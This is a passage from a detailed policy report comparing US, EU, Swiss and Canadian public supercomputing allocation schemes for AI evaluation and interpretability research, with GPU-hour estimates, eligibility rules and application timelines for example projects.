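| Educational Resources | Courses and training | Proposal of up to 3 pages | Similar to Research Resources |
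| Deep Partnerships | Close collaboration with a particular provider | Varies by partner | Varies by partner |

NSF caps the size of Start-Up awards, but Dahan and colleagues list no minimum request for any of the four types. At least two reviewers read each research proposal in a roughly monthly cycle. A committee then matches successful proposals to machines and may change the machine or the amount. According to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, an older version of the call, proposals submitted by the 15th get a decision by the end of the month. The wait can be as long as three months, plus one to three weeks to set up accounts, so it is safer to plan for that.

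Reviewers look closely at how applicants calculate the hours they request. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) describe a weak request for 18,000 node hours on servers with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU hours. The applicants mentioned earlier experiments that took 1,000 to 2,000 GPU hours but never showed how those led to the total. Michael and Middelkoop rate another request as excellent. It asked for 50,000 GPU hours, plus time on another type of AI chip, and the applicants had measured the compute used by one training run and listed the number of runs for each task. An evaluator can do the same calculation by counting models and repeated attempts instead of training runs, and can use a Start-Up project to make the first measurement.

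NAIRR accepts applications from US universities, nonprofits, federal research centres, and state, local and tribal agencies. The ALCF call admits startups and small businesses only if they have federal grants. Everyone on the project must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, though most machines do not require US citizenship. NSF considers only requests from institutional email addresses.

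### Evaluation as a listed use

NAIRR's example uses include benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security and trust. The small evaluation fits that description almost exactly, so applicants would not have to present it as a new method or a contribution to another science, as they might for some UK calls. Interpretability, security and trust are all in the programme's first focus area, which helps because reviewers score proposals on how well they match the focus areas.

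In the first call, in 2024, NSF gave priority to research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The ALCF version of the call, which opened that May, had a focus area on AI safety, reliability, security and privacy. The 2026 list no longer uses the word "safety", and most of its other areas concern using AI in science or building open tools. A proposal on deceptive behaviour in chatbots could still qualify under security and trust, but applicants would be wise to use those terms.

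NAIRR does not generally object to inference. The other request that Michael and Middelkoop rate as excellent was for no GPUs, only $16,000 of OpenAI tokens (the units of text that model companies charge for) to run an existing model on a public data service for a year. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the providers of hosted models in January 2026, which gives evaluators a way to test closed models.

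It also makes it harder to evaluate models independently. The committee that matches proposals to resources includes a representative of every provider. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to have their proposals hidden from the private partners, but an evaluator who wants OpenAI tokens to test an OpenAI model can't use this option. OpenAI could therefore learn about the test before it starts. Advance notice matters little for a standard benchmark, but it matters a good deal if the developer could prepare for the test.

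Deep Partnerships can be narrower. In 2025, Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in cloud credits for work on drug discovery, new materials and chip design, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*. General evaluation did not fit any of these areas. A partnership with IBM and the AI Alliance, an industry group, had two tracks, one of them for core AI projects, according to Red Hat Research's *Submissions open for IBM-AI Alliance National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot Projects*. Both partnerships accepted submissions for less than two months.

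All NAIRR projects must make their results openly available. NSF also publishes each project lead's name and affiliation, an abstract, and the resources awarded, so outsiders can see what kinds of research get time. Hubble, one project that used the pilot, is a family of open models that academic researchers trained to study how language models memorise text. Like the two safety projects on Isambard-AI, the project trained new models, although its purpose was to understand how models behave.

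### ACCESS credits

ACCESS covers every field of study, from physics to the humanities, and does not require projects to involve AI. It awards most projects credits, which the project lead exchanges for time on one or more of the programme's computers. One credit is worth about an hour on one ordinary processor core, and an hour on a GPU requires many more credits.

ACCESS's *Project Types* lists four sizes of project. Credits convert to different amounts of time on each machine, so the table below gives them as GPU hours on DeltaAI. These hours can be compared fairly directly with the example projects, because DeltaAI has four GPUs per node, of the same type as Isambard-AI's.

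| Project type | Maximum credits | GPU hours on DeltaAI | Application | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | 3,000 | Short overview | Check of eligibility and suitability |
| Discover | 1.5 million | 11,250 | 1 page | Check of eligibility and suitability |
| Accelerate | 3 million | 22,500 | Up to 3 pages | Panel |
| Maximize | Awarded directly in machine time | No general maximum | Up to 10 pages | Panel, twice a year |

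Illinois Computes' *DeltaAI* lists the limit for a Discover project as 11,250 GPU hours. Dividing the project's 1.5 million credits by that limit gives an exchange rate of about 133 credits per GPU hour. The University of Michigan's *Getting Started with the NSF ACCESS Program* lists 7 GPU hours for 1,000 credits, which matches if the guide rounded down from 7.5.

Smaller requests are handled very quickly. The wait is under 24 hours for most requests, according to slides from a presentation on ACCESS hosted by NJEdge (2026), though the programme's policies allow for two weeks. ACCESS releases only half the credits at the start, and the project lead has to submit a progress report of up to three pages to get the rest.

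The small evaluation needs 1,920 GPU hours, or about 256,000 credits, which is well within an Explore award. The first half of the award would provide 1,500 GPU hours, enough for three of the four models. The researcher would then report on those three and test the fourth.

The mid-size interpretability study needs 23,040 GPU hours, or about 3.07 million credits, which is 540 GPU hours over the Accelerate limit. Ending the study a day and a half early would bring it under the limit, so the gap that excludes this project from the current UK routes is only a minor problem here. The first half of the credits would keep the 16 GPUs running for 29 days, and the team would need to send its progress report a couple of weeks before then to keep the model loaded.

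The large evaluation campaign would use about 13.3 million credits, so it needs a Maximize award. The next application window runs from 15 December 2026 to 31 January 2027. In the two previous rounds, awards started about two months after the window closed. ACCESS's *Announcements* (2025) reports that an earlier round gave 90 projects a total of more than 4 million GPU hours, and that the average project received 90% of its request. At about 100,000 GPU hours, the campaign would be large for that group but not extraordinary. It would also occupy 64 of DeltaAI's 456 GPUs for 65 days, so the panel might well move part of it to another machine.

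### What the credits can buy

ACCESS credits do not guarantee time on a machine. According to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, the provider that runs a machine can reduce or refuse an exchange of credits for time if the work doesn't suit the machine or the machine is too busy. Providers can also change their exchange rates. An evaluator who needs a particular GPU should check with the provider before planning work that depends on it.

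DeltaAI's technical limits make it better suited to evaluation than to interpretability. According to ACCESS's description of the machine, an interactive job can use at most four nodes, and each user can have at most eight node hours of interactive jobs running. The mid-size study uses four nodes, so its interactive sessions could last only two hours, compared with eight on Isambard-AI. The team would have to do most of its work through the ordinary queue, planning experiments in advance instead of adjusting them as results came in.

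Jetstream2, a research cloud at Indiana University, is better suited to interpretability work on small models. Users get a virtual server that stays on until they switch it off. One credit equals one Jetstream2 service unit, and a sample course request in Michael and Middelkoop's slides uses a rate of 32 units an hour for a server with about half an A100, an older data-centre GPU. Running that server continuously for a year would use about 280,000 credits, which fits within an Explore award. Half an A100 can hold a model with a few billion parameters. Researchers need to "shelve" the server when they are not using it, because Jetstream2 still charges half the normal rate for a server that is only stopped.

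### Who may lead or join an ACCESS project

An ACCESS project lead must be a US-based researcher or educator, at graduate-student level or above, with an eligible organisation. Postdoctoral researchers can lead projects of any size. Graduate students can lead small ones with their advisor's support. Most of ACCESS's policy text allows them to lead Explore and Discover projects, but one passage restricts most of them to Explore. ACCESS's *For Graduate Students* lists both types, so a student with a good case could reasonably apply for Discover.

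Nonprofits qualify for ACCESS if they are directly associated with research or education. Companies can apply too, even without a federal grant, but they must publish their work openly and go through extra screening to show that they will. ACCESS, like NAIRR, would therefore be a poor choice for an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement with a model developer.

Unaffiliated researchers, including people who are retired or self-employed, cannot lead or join an ACCESS project. ACCESS introduced this rule in response to a July 2025 NSF notice on research security. A researcher at a foreign university can join a US-led project as a collaborator if neither the person nor the university is on a list of restricted parties, but an American who has left a university job to work independently cannot. ACCESS also checks that each person's email address matches their organisation. One mismatch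 on a team stops the whole project from making new requests, including the one that releases the second half of its credits.

An adjunct post, or any other official appointment at a university or nonprofit research institution, satisfies the rule. Getting one is probably the most practical way for an unaffiliated researcher in the US to gain access, much as an honorary post is at Bristol. The rule requires an institution to vouch for the researcher, which may help with security, but it does not test whether the researcher can do the work.

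A project lead with several merit-reviewed grants can have a separate ACCESS project for each. A lead without such a grant can have only one research project, and reviewers must assess its scientific merit as well as its computing plan. These rules become more restrictive when grants are harder to get. Allen and Taufer report that NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year and that its success rate fell from 26% to 19%.

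### Department of Energy machines

DOE, by contrast, runs some of the largest machines in the world, and in its main competitions it selects research that needs them or that serves its missions.

INCITE favours projects that need a leadership-class machine, meaning one of the department's largest. Evaluation projects have trouble showing that need because their work splits easily into smaller jobs. Even the large campaign would use only 16 nodes of four GPUs each, and it could run equally well on several smaller computers.

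The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), the department's other main competition, sets a maximum request for each machine. DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* limits requests to 2 million of the 20 million node hours available on Frontier, and to 300,000 of the 1.25 million available on the GPU nodes of Perlmutter, a machine in California. The department does not review preliminary proposals that ask for more. An evaluator would fit within these limits, since the large campaign's 24,960 node hours are about 8% of the Perlmutter maximum. Whether the subject qualifies is less clear. OLCF's *Project Allocation Requests*, an archived guide from 2013, describes ALCC as serving the department's energy mission, national emergencies, and efforts to broaden the community of people who can use such machines. An evaluation of general-purpose chatbots would have to qualify under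 the last of these.

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), which runs Perlmutter, has a more accessible programme for AI work. Its 2026 AI for Science call offered each project up to 10,000 GPU node hours at first, or 40,000 GPU hours, since each node has four A100s. Teams that used the time well could get more. Applicants did not have to be existing users. NERSC reviewed proposals as they arrived, with full consideration for those submitted by 30 April, and awarded time expires on 19 January 2027.

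On size alone, the award would easily cover the small evaluation. Whether it would cover the mid-size study depends on which A100s the study got. Sixteen 80 GB A100s could hold the model with room for activations, and the study would stay at 23,040 GPU hours. With 40 GB A100s, it would need 32 GPUs for the same total memory, and 60 days would take 46,080 GPU hours, more than the initial award. The large campaign would need about two and a half times the award.

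Scope is again the main obstacle. NERSC wanted teams with expertise in deep learning for science, early results, and work relevant to the missions of the DOE Office of Science. A study of whether a model gives reliable advice on materials or fusion could fit those missions, but a study of whether a model deceives its users probably could not, however well the applicants justified the GPU hours.

### The same projects and applicants in the US

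The table covers the two NSF programmes, since the DOE competitions depend more on subject than on size.

| Applicant | Small evaluation (1,920 GPU hours) | Mid-size interpretability study (23,040) | Large evaluation campaign (99,840) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University lecturer | ACCESS Explore or NAIRR Research Resources | ACCESS Accelerate if slightly shortened, or NAIRR Research Resources | ACCESS Maximize or NAIRR Research Resources |
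| Nonprofit researcher | Same as the lecturer | Same as the lecturer | Same as the lecturer, with a weaker claim if Maximize is oversubscribed |
| Unaffiliated researcher | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |

The nonprofit researcher is much better off than in the UK. Neither programme's eligibility rules require the charity to pay a share of the project's costs or to be formally recognised as a research organisation, but it does need its own email domain and a credible link to research.

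A charity that relies on donations is at a disadvantage for the largest ACCESS awards. Reviewers check that the team has enough money and staff to finish the work. When the panel recommends far more time than the machines can supply, ACCESS cuts large awards proportionally more than small ones and gives priority to projects with NSF grants. The charity could therefore pass the review and still lose much of its award. NAIRR may be the better choice for its large campaign, but the request for almost 100,000 GPU hours would be nearly twice Michael and Middelkoop's 50,000-hour example and would need strong evidence that the team could use the time.

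Startups in the US can use NAIRR only if they have a federal grant, and ACCESS only for work they will publish. In the UK, by contrast, they have more routes to shared supercomputers than any other group.

### Who uses the national machines

Formal eligibility is broad, but most use comes from research-intensive universities. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at R1 universities, the US category for the most research-intensive institutions, made up about 71% of users of the national resources from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions in all 50 states, so the remaining users are spread thinly across many institutions.

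Some concentration is unsurprising, because R1 universities employ many of the people who do this kind of research. The figures also predate NAIRR and mostly cover the years of XSEDE, the programme that ACCESS replaced, so they cannot show whether ACCESS's short forms and quick approvals have changed the pattern. Allen and Taufer argue that researchers elsewhere often have less time and less help with applications, and may not know how to use the programmes. If so, a one-page form removes only part of the difficulty. An evaluator at a small college may still have no colleague who has run a job on a supercomputer and no staff to help when a job fails. The Operations Center's training and support could help that person more than a larger award.

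In 2026, NSF announced a $100 million programme to support up to 10 state and regional AI hubs, describing access to AI infrastructure as highly uneven. NSF will pay for coordination, training and teaching materials, while states, universities, companies and philanthropies are to contribute the computers. The computing available to researchers will therefore depend on how much the partners in each region can afford.

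### ACCESS after 2027

NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027. In its plan for the final year of that funding, ACCESS prioritises simplifying the service and preparing a handover to successor programmes. When ACCESS took over from XSEDE, it honoured existing allocations until their end dates, which is a reassuring precedent. But a project lead whose grant runs to 2029 cannot be sure that today's credit limits, exchange rates or project types will last that long.

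Some of the machines are also funded only until a set date. PSC's *Bridges-2* gives 30 September 2027 as the end of NSF funding for Bridges-2, a Pittsburgh supercomputer that serves both ACCESS and NAIRR users. Replacing such machines is getting harder. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* warns that the number of users and the cost of hardware are both rising faster than public investment.

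Ellen Zegura, the acting head of NSF's computing directorate, expects the agency to be unable to afford the most advanced hardware. In FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*, she argues for broad access one level below it, close enough that a promising idea can still move up. That level would be enough for many evaluations, which can run on older GPUs with enough memory. Interpretability researchers who want to study the largest open-weight models would be limited sooner, because those models need far more GPUs if the GPUs are older.

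## European Union: EuroHPC and the AI Factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers jointly with European governments. By January 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update*, its machines had about 30,000 GPUs and it had awarded time to 2,334 projects. EuroHPC allocates between 35% and 50% of the time on each machine, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. The countries that helped pay for the machine allocate the rest, which is how Norway's computing agency could give Qian and colleagues time on LUMI.

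An AI Factory is a support centre attached to one of these supercomputers. It offers users training, data and engineering help as well as computing time. EuroHPC has chosen 19 sites, along with 13 "antennas" that give people in other countries remote access. In January 2026 many of the factories were still waiting for their new machines, and several were offering time on older systems such as LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain.

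### A business track and a science track

EuroHPC splits its computing time for AI into two tracks. The industrial track has three access modes, called Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale. The science track has one, AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects. Scientists can also apply for EuroHPC's general modes, which are older and cover all kinds of computing.

| Access mode | Eligible applicants | GPU hours | Duration | Selection | Usual wait |
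|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small and medium companies | 5,000 | 1 to 3 months | Eligibility and technical check | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small and medium companies | 10,000 to 50,000 | 1 to 3 months | Eligibility and technical check | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Small and medium companies | 50,000 to 2.4 million | 3 to 12 months | Expert panel | 10 working days after a cut-off |
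| AI for Science | Scientists, public bodies, companies in EU research projects | 80,000 to 360,000 | 6 months | Peer review | 1 month after a cut-off |
| Benchmark (general) | Researchers and software developers | 800 to 10,000 | Up to 3 months | Technical check | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Development (general) | Researchers and software developers | 3,200 to 18,000 | 12 months | Technical check | 2 to 3 weeks |
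| Regular (general) | Science, industry, public sector | 80,000 or more | 12 months | Peer review | 4 months after a cut-off |

The sizes come from the Czech National Competence Centre in HPC's *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*, a presentation from late 2025. It gives the science and general modes in node hours, which the table converts to GPU hours at four GPUs per node. Under EuroHPC's current rules, the boundary between the two larger industrial modes is still 50,000 GPU hours. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* gives that as the maximum for Fast Lane, and its *AI Factories Access Calls* describes Large Scale as the mode for anything above it. For Playground and the science track, EuroHPC lists the hours for each machine and can change them, so applicants should check the call before planning around 5,000 or 80,000.

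### Two working days or three months

A small company can apply for Playground or Fast Lane at any time. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* requires a short application explaining why the proposal is relevant. Staff check that the company is eligible and that the work can run on the machine the company has chosen. Proposals do not compete, and EuroHPC handles them in the order they arrive. Fast Lane works in much the same way but is for companies that already know how to use a supercomputer.

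In its call for the science track, EuroHPC JU (2025) set six cut-off dates for 2026, mostly about two months apart, and promises access within a month of each. Someone who just missed the June date might have had to wait until the start of October. The last date this year is 11 December, and the call does not yet list any for 2027. Technical staff and outside experts review every proposal for excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. EuroHPC then makes awards in order of arrival, so a good proposal submitted on the last day may be too late to get time on the requested machine. In spring 2026, heavy demand had made Leonardo and Luxembourg's MeluXina unavailable to science applicants, according to a copy of the call published by Granted AI, a grants directory.

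The size of the awards explains part of the difference. At the $2.50 per GPU hour used for the example projects, even the smallest science award is worth $200,000, so expert review seems reasonable. But a startup can get up to 50,000 GPU hours, worth $125,000, without anyone assessing its project's merit. An expert panel does review Large Scale applications for innovation and impact, though these applicants still get an answer much sooner than scientists do. Granted AI's *Large Scale Access to AI factories* lists two cut-offs in most months of 2026 and approval within 10 working days.

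EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) lets research projects that already have EU funding pass without further evaluation and gives them priority. This avoids reviewing the same project twice, but it also puts researchers without an EU grant behind those who have one, whatever the quality of their proposals.

For evaluators, the wait is probably a bigger problem than the criteria. A company that tests AI models could have GPUs for a new open-weight model two or three days after downloading it. A university group might start three months later, when the developer may already have replaced the model.

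### A minimum of 80,000 GPU hours

The science track's minimum request is 20,000 node hours, or 80,000 GPU hours on nodes with four GPUs. This is about 42 times what the small evaluation needs and three and a half times what the mid-size interpretability study needs. Running the mid-size study for longer would not use up the award, because science awards last six months and 16 GPUs running continuously for that time would use only about 70,000 GPU hours. Even the same study on Kimi K3, a larger model, would need only a little over half the minimum.

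An interpretability group could reach the minimum by combining several studies. Four mid-size studies would need 92,160 GPU hours, and comparing four large models might well be better science than studying one, because it would show whether a finding holds across models. The team would need enough people to run at least two studies at once, since four 60-day studies run one after another would not fit into six months. A doctoral student working alone on one good question about one model could not sensibly apply.

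Regular Access doesn't help with projects of this size. Its minimum is 20,000 node hours on the GPU nodes of LUMI and MareNostrum 5, and 25,000 on Leonardo's. The Regular Access call allows four months between the cut-off and the start of access (EuroHPC JU, 2025). The Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations lists only two deadlines for 2026, in March and September.

### Benchmark and Development Access

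The smaller general modes are big enough for some of this work, but EuroHPC restricts their use. On a supercomputer, benchmarking usually means measuring how fast a program runs and how well it spreads across many processors, which differs from the term's meaning in AI evaluation. In the Benchmark Access call, EuroHPC JU (2025) allows both these tests and tests of AI applications, but expects the results to support a later application for Regular Access or Extreme Scale Access, the largest general mode.

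The small evaluation needs 480 node hours, which is within the 200 to 2,500 range for Benchmark awards. A team could fairly present it as the pilot for a much larger campaign, but would have a weak claim if it only wanted to test four models and publish the scores.

Development Access is more promising for interpretability. EuroHPC JU (2025) describes the mode's purpose as work on code and algorithms and "development of AI application methods". Building a new tool for reading a model's activations would arguably fit this description, though applying an existing tool to one more model would fit less well. Like Benchmark Access, this mode is meant to prepare users for a larger application.

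The largest Development award is 4,500 node hours, and the mid-size study needs 5,760. If the team can manage with 12 GPUs instead of 16, the study needs 4,320 node hours and just fits. The award lasts a year, which is long enough. The study might still not fit, because EuroHPC sets the award separately for each machine and some machines have no GPUs, so the largest award may not be available on GPU nodes. The calculation also assumes GPUs with 96 GB of memory, and the study would need more GPUs if each had less memory.

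Benchmark and Development access are both quick, with monthly cut-offs and no scientific peer review, but they cover only small preparatory projects. Scientists may also find it hard to use them often. EuroHPC receives so many proposals that it limits these awards to a monthly quota, and an applicant's second proposal in the same month has to wait behind other applicants' first ones.

A startup could run the mid-size study through Fast Lane without any of these adjustments. Fast Lane comfortably covers the 23,040 GPU hours, and 60 days is within its three-month limit. It also doesn't require the study to lead to anything bigger.

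### Eligible applicants

According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, only industry applicants can use the industrial track. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* adds that this track is free for small and medium AI companies, including startups, and that other companies can pay for the time they use. The science track is open to universities, research institutes and public authorities, and to companies that are part of an EU-funded research project.

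A nonprofit has a reasonable chance on the science track. EuroHPC's general eligibility rules admit any European organisation, specifically including private research institutions, that does open research and makes the results freely available. LUMI describes the science track as mainly for publicly funded research, but the call covers scientific users whether or not a national or European programme funds them. A charity funded by donations could therefore be eligible, though it would still need to show that it is a research institution and not, for example, a campaigning group. A charity that sells evaluations to companies could try to argue that it belongs to the industrial sector, where the award sizes would suit it better, but it should ask EuroHPC's helpdesk first.

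Unaffiliated researchers have no category on either track. In a 2024 call for AI projects that came before the current tracks, EuroHPC JU (2024) required the project leader to have an employment contract with the applicant organisation. The current eligibility rules are also written for people in universities, institutes, public bodies and companies.

Starting a company may be a more realistic option here than in the UK. Playground is for new users and startups, has no competitive selection, and provides more than twice the GPU hours that the small evaluation needs. A researcher who registered a small business and planned to offer model testing as a service could plausibly qualify, but could not do so as a private individual with the same plan. However, EuroHPC provides the time for innovation, so applying only to publish a paper would stretch the scheme's purpose.

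The FAQs list more than 40 eligible countries, including non-EU countries such as the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Israel and Ukraine, although the list for a particular machine depends on when EuroHPC bought it. In October 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Canada would also join the network (UA.News' *Canada to join EU supercomputer network*). British researchers can apply to EuroHPC as well as to AIRR. A project between AIRR's limits of 15,000 and 50,000 GPU hours is too small for EuroHPC's science track, whose minimum is above 50,000, but Development Access could fill part of the gap for a study that really does develop new methods.

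Successful applicants have few obligations. They acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, contribute to its events and submit a final report.

### Running models, and the planned cloud services

The science call covers research that relies on AI models as part of its workflow, which allows running a model as well as training one. NCC Montenegro's *EuroHPC JU Call for Proposals*, a guide from the country's supercomputing support centre, lists the call's purposes as training, testing and scaling AI models. The call also focuses on ethical AI and large language models. An evaluation of deception in chatbots therefore fits more clearly here than in the UK's open access call, which lists priority sciences. The main risk is that reviewers expect AI to be a tool for studying something else. NCC Montenegro, for instance, writes of models "applied to real scientific challenges", so applicants who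 study the model itself should explain why that is a scientific question.

Machines that run queued jobs are poorly suited to deployment, which means keeping a model running so that other people can use it. EuroHPC intends to handle deployment through cloud services at the AI Factories. *AI Factories Update* lists inference, fine-tuning and deployment among the purposes of these services, which could be as useful for interpretability as commercial cloud servers. But the access modes in the same presentation are the ones in the table above, plus Extreme Scale, and none is specifically for cloud services, so a university researcher has no obvious way to apply for them.

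In July 2026, EuroHPC invited bids to build up to seven AI Gigafactories, which are much larger data centres that companies and public bodies will own and run together. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports up to €10 billion in EU and national funding. It reports that businesses, academia and public authorities are meant to use the sites for training, fine-tuning and inference, with secure cloud environments for users. EuroHPC and several governments plan to buy computing time from the operators, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026).

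Playtech.ro's *Gigafabricile AI ale Europei* (2026) gives deadlines of 3 December 2026 for bids to build the larger sites and 4 February 2027 for the medium-sized ones, with operation about 18 months after selection. The second half of 2028 is therefore an optimistic date for the first users. Whether academic evaluators benefit will depend on how EuroHPC divides up the time it buys. If it keeps a minimum request of 80,000 GPU hours for scientists, small evaluations will be no easier to run, even on hardware designed for inference.

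### Why businesses get the faster route

According to EU Reporter, when EU governments agreed their position on the AI Factories in 2024, they called for special access conditions, including dedicated access for startups and small companies, and for fair access for a larger number of public and private users. The AI Factories home page now describes the aim as "expanding and scaling business innovation for SMEs and Startups" (SMEs are small and medium-sized enterprises).

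EuroHPC JU (2025) says in a press release on the antennas that it made applications faster and simpler to suit industry. In July 2026, the European Commission also adopted a voluntary charter to make it easier for companies to use research facilities in general. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the commissioner responsible, said companies need such facilities to test ideas and reach the market more quickly, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils charter to ease business access to research infrastructure*.

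There is a good case for this, since a startup with a few months of money left cannot wait for peer review, and Europe has far fewer large AI companies than the United States. The 2025 access policy also limits the industrial track to only 30% of EuroHPC's share of computing time. It limits the AI science track to 25%, which leaves at least 45% for other uses, including the general access modes that scientists have traditionally used.

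The weakness is that the argument from speed applies to evaluators too. EuroHPC also requires no scientific review of a 23,000-hour project from a company but considers the same project from a university too small to review, with no obvious reason for the difference. It could fix most of this by opening a Fast Lane for researchers within the science track's 25%, which would take no time away from companies.

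Businesses also get priority in EuroHPC's most ambitious AI scheme, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which offered up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year to build a large model. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* lists one or more companies as essential and academic partners as optional. Outside researchers may still benefit, because the teams had to commit to giving the wider community access to their models, though these researchers will need somewhere to run them.

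### The example projects in Europe

The table includes a small AI company for comparison.

| Applicant | Small evaluation (1,920 GPU hours) | Mid-size interpretability study (23,040) | Large evaluation campaign (99,840) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University lecturer | Benchmark, if it prepares a larger application | Development, if it creates new methods and fits on 12 GPUs | AI for Science |
| Nonprofit researcher | Same as the lecturer, if the charity counts as a research institution | Same as the lecturer, on the same condition | AI for Science, on the same condition |
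| Unaffiliated researcher | No category | No category | No category |
| Small AI company | Playground | Fast Lane | Large Scale |

The lecturer's largest project is the easiest to place. The campaign needs 24,960 node hours, which is above the minimum and well below the maximum of 90,000, and its 65 days fit easily into a six-month award. If the lecturer submits a proposal by 11 December, the campaign could be running by mid-January. In the UK, no access route is open for the same campaign.

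Small evaluations are harder to fit into EuroHPC's access rules than into those of every other programme covered so far, where a short form is enough. A lecturer whose project doesn't qualify for Benchmark Access would do better to ask for part of the national share of a EuroHPC machine, or to rent GPUs commercially.

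## Switzerland and Canada: published minimum request sizes

The largest programme at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) accepts only projects that need at least a million GPU hours, compared with EuroHPC's minimum of 80,000 for scientists. Canada has a far lower minimum, which it raised in 2024. It published the number of applications before and after the change, which gives some evidence of what minimums achieve.

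### Four schemes on one Swiss machine

CSCS runs Alps, a supercomputer with more than 10,000 GPUs of the same type as Isambard-AI's, and awards some of the computing time itself. The Swiss AI Initiative, which belongs to the federal technical universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, awards time on Alps to AI projects. Its *Compute Grants & Calls for Collaboration* gives the initiative's 2026 budget as 10 to 20 million GPU hours.

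| Scheme | GPU hours per project | Duration | Project lead | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI small grant | Up to 32,000 | 6 months | Researcher at an academic or public research institution, with a Swiss academic on the team | Monthly |
| CSCS small project | Up to 32,000 | Up to 1 year | Swiss academic at postdoctoral level or above | Technical check, within 2 months |
| Swiss AI large grant | Aimed at more than 500,000 | 1 year | Senior researcher at a Swiss public institution | External reviewers, two calls a year |
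| CHRONOS Tier-0 | At least 1 million | 1 year | Academic at postdoctoral level or above | Three reviewers and a panel, once a year |

The two small schemes have the same maximum, because 8,000 node hours on four-GPU nodes come to 32,000 GPU hours. CSCS also mentions a limit of 10,000 node hours, so 8,000 is safer for planning. The AI grants suit evaluators better, because the EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* overview describes them as grants for projects that need large-scale training, evaluation or deployment. CSCS small projects are open to any science, but only to groups with no other time at CSCS. CSCS intends them as a first step towards a larger application.

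Either scheme would cover the 23,040 GPU hours that the mid-size interpretability study needs and leave almost 9,000 for repeating experiments. No scheme now open to UK universities fits the study as well. The same study on Kimi K3 would need 32 GPUs and run out of hours after 41 of its 60 days.

CSCS sets the minimum CHRONOS request at 250,000 node hours, or 1 million GPU hours, and expects "highly parallel and scalable simulations". Applicants who don't already use Alps must first complete a preparatory project to test their code. The large evaluation campaign would meet neither requirement, because it needs only about a tenth of the minimum and is not a simulation.

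### Between 32,000 and 500,000 GPU hours

The large campaign needs 99,840 GPU hours, which is three times the maximum for a small AI grant and a fifth of the size intended for the large call. The UK's gap, between 15,000 and 50,000 GPU hours, is narrower.

The Swiss AI Initiative's *Call for Large Grants* for spring 2025 described requests above 500,000 GPU hours as typical but allowed smaller ones. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* notice for the autumn call also allowed smaller requests.

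The 2026 rules no longer mention smaller amounts. EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* programme page says only that requests "can exceed 500K compute hours", which reads as permission to ask for more, not as a minimum. However, the Initiative's home page describes the call as being for projects above 500,000 hours. The rules don't clearly exclude a request for 100,000 hours, but they don't explicitly allow one either, so it is safer to ask the organisers before writing a full proposal. The latest call closed on 14 September 2026. CSCS also has a National call for larger projects, which might suit a Swiss academic whose project the Initiative rejected.

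The gap is unfortunate because the large call suits AI safety research. In 2025, the Initiative included AI safety in the areas where it specifically wanted proposals, and listed evaluation and alignment among the core capabilities it wanted to advance. The EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* announcement for the 2026 call keeps all three. A team studying deception in chatbots would fit this call more easily than the UK's open access call. The team would still have to produce results that others can freely use, and show that the project meets several of the Initiative's criteria, such as collaboration between research groups.

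According to the same announcement, the third large call distributed 8.5 million GPU hours, enough for 17 projects of 500,000 hours or 85 campaigns like the example. Concentrating the time makes sense if the aim is to train new models, since a training run that stops halfway is of little use. Safety evaluations seldom need close to 500,000 hours, and a lower minimum for them alone would place little burden on the Initiative.

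According to its submission site, the Swiss AI Initiative can add support from its engineers to a large grant of computing time and, in exceptional cases, up to 200,000 Swiss francs for staff and research costs.

### Swiss rules on affiliation and seniority

The Initiative changed its eligibility rules for applicants between 2025 and 2026. The 2025 large call required at least one scientific lead with a permanent or tenure-track post at ETH Zurich, EPFL or one of four associated research institutes. Other applicants could come from elsewhere, including companies and foreign institutions.

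In 2026, the lead applicant could come from any Swiss public university or research institution and did not need a permanent post, only one that lasted the whole project. A doctorate and two years of research experience were enough if the person could work independently. Co-applicants needed only a doctorate and could work abroad, but they also had to belong to public institutions. Nonprofits and companies could join only as partners, who could not request or use computing time.

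A postdoctoral researcher at a cantonal university therefore gained access, while a safety nonprofit lost it. The nonprofit's staff can help design an evaluation but cannot run it on Alps. Swissnex's *Open Call* for small grants lists researchers from academic institutions and public research organisations as eligible, so a private nonprofit does not clearly qualify there either. An unaffiliated researcher cannot get access through any of the four schemes.

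CSCS requires applicants to hold at least a postdoctoral post, so doctoral students must apply through their supervisors. It can close a project if the lead leaves academia before it ends. CHRONOS admits academics from other countries, but few AI evaluators have a project large enough for it.

### Canada's competition and its unit of account

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada coordinates the country's national research computers. Faculty members who need guaranteed priority on them enter the annual Resource Allocation Competition. The latest round closed on 3 November 2026, according to SHARCNET's *Press Releases*. Applicants in the previous round got their results in the spring, so anyone who missed this deadline may have to wait until early 2028 for an award.

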